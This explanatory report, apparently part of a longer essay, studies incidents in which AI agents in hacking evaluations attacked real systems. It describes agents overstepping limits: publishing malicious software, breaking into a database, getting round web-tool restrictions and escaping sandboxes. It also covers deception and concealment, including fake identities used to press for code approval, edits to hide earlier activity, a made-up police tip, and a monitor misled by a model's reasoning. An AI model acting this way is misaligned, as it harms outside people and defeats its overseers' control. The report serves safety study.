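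Anthropic considers the case of Claude Mythos 5 the most serious. The model planned to reach the flag by publishing malicious software in a public library, expecting its target to install it from there. It needed an email address to open a publishing account, so it looked for a phone number to get the address and for money to pay for the number. It failed to get the money but found a free email service, and published the software more than 1,300 actions after choosing the plan. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to enter a real company's database. The model was preparing another attempt when the session timed out.

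Here the model adopted subgoals several levels deep, and one of them was to gain resources, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. But the model needed the money for a phone number and abandoned the search once it had another way to get an email address. The case is much stronger evidence that agents will pursue resources as a means than that they will keep accumulating them.

### Why the agents went on

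In July, Anthropic reported the first three cases after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, and suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the attacks to recklessness, meaning a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm, and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions.

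The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. During the run, it clearly recognized signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. Anthropic also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 chose its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. It then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. Only telling it outright that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan in 22% of replays.

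Like the portfolio agents that Arike and colleagues studied, Mythos 5 may have persisted partly because it was copying its own earlier behaviour. Anthropic tested the effect of inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between.

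Training affects how readily a model gives up. Some of Anthropic's early training tasks contained a genuine obstacle, and a model earned reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. It chose the version without them because employees found it much more usable and weak evidence suggested that the tasks made models lazy. Like the dog breeders in Boudry and Friederich's comparison, Anthropic was selecting for a trait people liked, but the version it chose was also worse at stopping. Anthropic now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

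Motivated reasoning can lead a model to quit a difficult task early as well as to keep working on it. In 18.6% of the training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning in Mythos 5, the model had made up an excuse to give up.

### A case with concealment

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone.

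In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, where a person had to approve the change. The agent created several fake identities and used them to press for approval. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The reviewer refused the code, and AISI shut down all the runs within an hour of its first security alert.

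Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in the four cases it assessed in September, but the AISI case shows that the same model could conceal what it had done when concealment helped with the task. AISI concludes that the agent was trying to complete the challenge and that deception was a by-product. Faulty prompts only partly explain the behaviour. Some led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope, but in other runs it behaved the same way despite having all the instructions it needed for a legitimate solution.

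Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the challenge in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other developers' models, though the problem was worse in Mythos 5.

### Small workarounds and long, aimless runs

Anthropic also found milder cases in its tests and its staff's own use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) sorts them into four kinds. In two of these, Claude got around a restriction. It reached data that required an access token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. In the other two, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted sensitive forms on real websites.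 *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude made up a tip and submitted it to the police through one of these forms. Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal impact and were much less serious than the break-ins.

Agents in long public runs have often drifted from their assigned goals. In 2025 Anthropic's Project Vend put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small office shop for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. Customers talked it into discounts, and it sold some goods at a loss. It announced that it would end its discount codes, then brought them back within days. In a later phase, newer models ran the business better, but the AI shopkeeper and its AI manager sometimes spent the night chatting about eternal transcendence.

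The AI Village, a public project by the nonprofit Sage, gave several agents their own computers and a shared chat, and set them open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. In its first weeks in 2025, an agent running GPT-4o kept pausing itself for no clear reason, and the organizers replaced it.

These early agents were much weaker than Mythos 5, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do. But they had the kind of goal that should give an agent the most reason to gather resources, and the shopkeeper gave its resources away. A broad goal doesn't produce much power-seeking in an agent that can't keep pursuing it. The hacking agents had the narrow goal of finding a specific flag, and in Anthropic's four cases they pursued it for 10 to 34 hours.

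### Did any goal outlive its task?

In its four cases, Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task. But the cases were poor tests of this, because none of Anthropic's accounts describes an agent that captured its flag and then carried on. The nearest evidence is that the research model was ready to quit once it had permission, which suggests that its goal didn't outlast the assignment.

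One of AISI's agents posted public messages offering to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had set up. Later agents found these instructions and used them. But AISI had given every agent the same challenge, so the messages only passed on a way to reach a goal the later agents already had.

The assigned goal of finding the flag explains each of the break-ins, so none of them required a motive that nobody had assigned. In work that follows up its blackmail scenarios, however, Anthropic has described models acting on their own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model.

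The incidents also can't tell us how often agents behave like this. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle harms nobody and doesn't lead to an incident report. The rate also depends heavily on which runs we count:

| Runs counted | Cases found |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's first review of cybersecurity tests | 3 incidents in 141,006 runs |
| AISI's challenge, all models | 10 of 122 runs (8%) |
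| AISI's challenge, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 runs (21%) |
| Anthropic's simulations designed to provoke such behaviour, Mythos 5 only | 82% of 150 runs |

Anthropic found that the newer Mythos 5.1 took at least one severely harmful action in 33% of the simulated runs. The problem also appeared outside hacking exercises. In simulations of other kinds of technical work, Mythos 5 tried to break out of its sandbox in 59% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

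Developers could also be missing cases. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, so the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The wider search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed an agent that pursued its own aim entirely within Anthropic's systems. One of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it was given the model's reasoning, but about half when the reasoning was removed, so the model's claims to be in a simulation had misled the monitor too.
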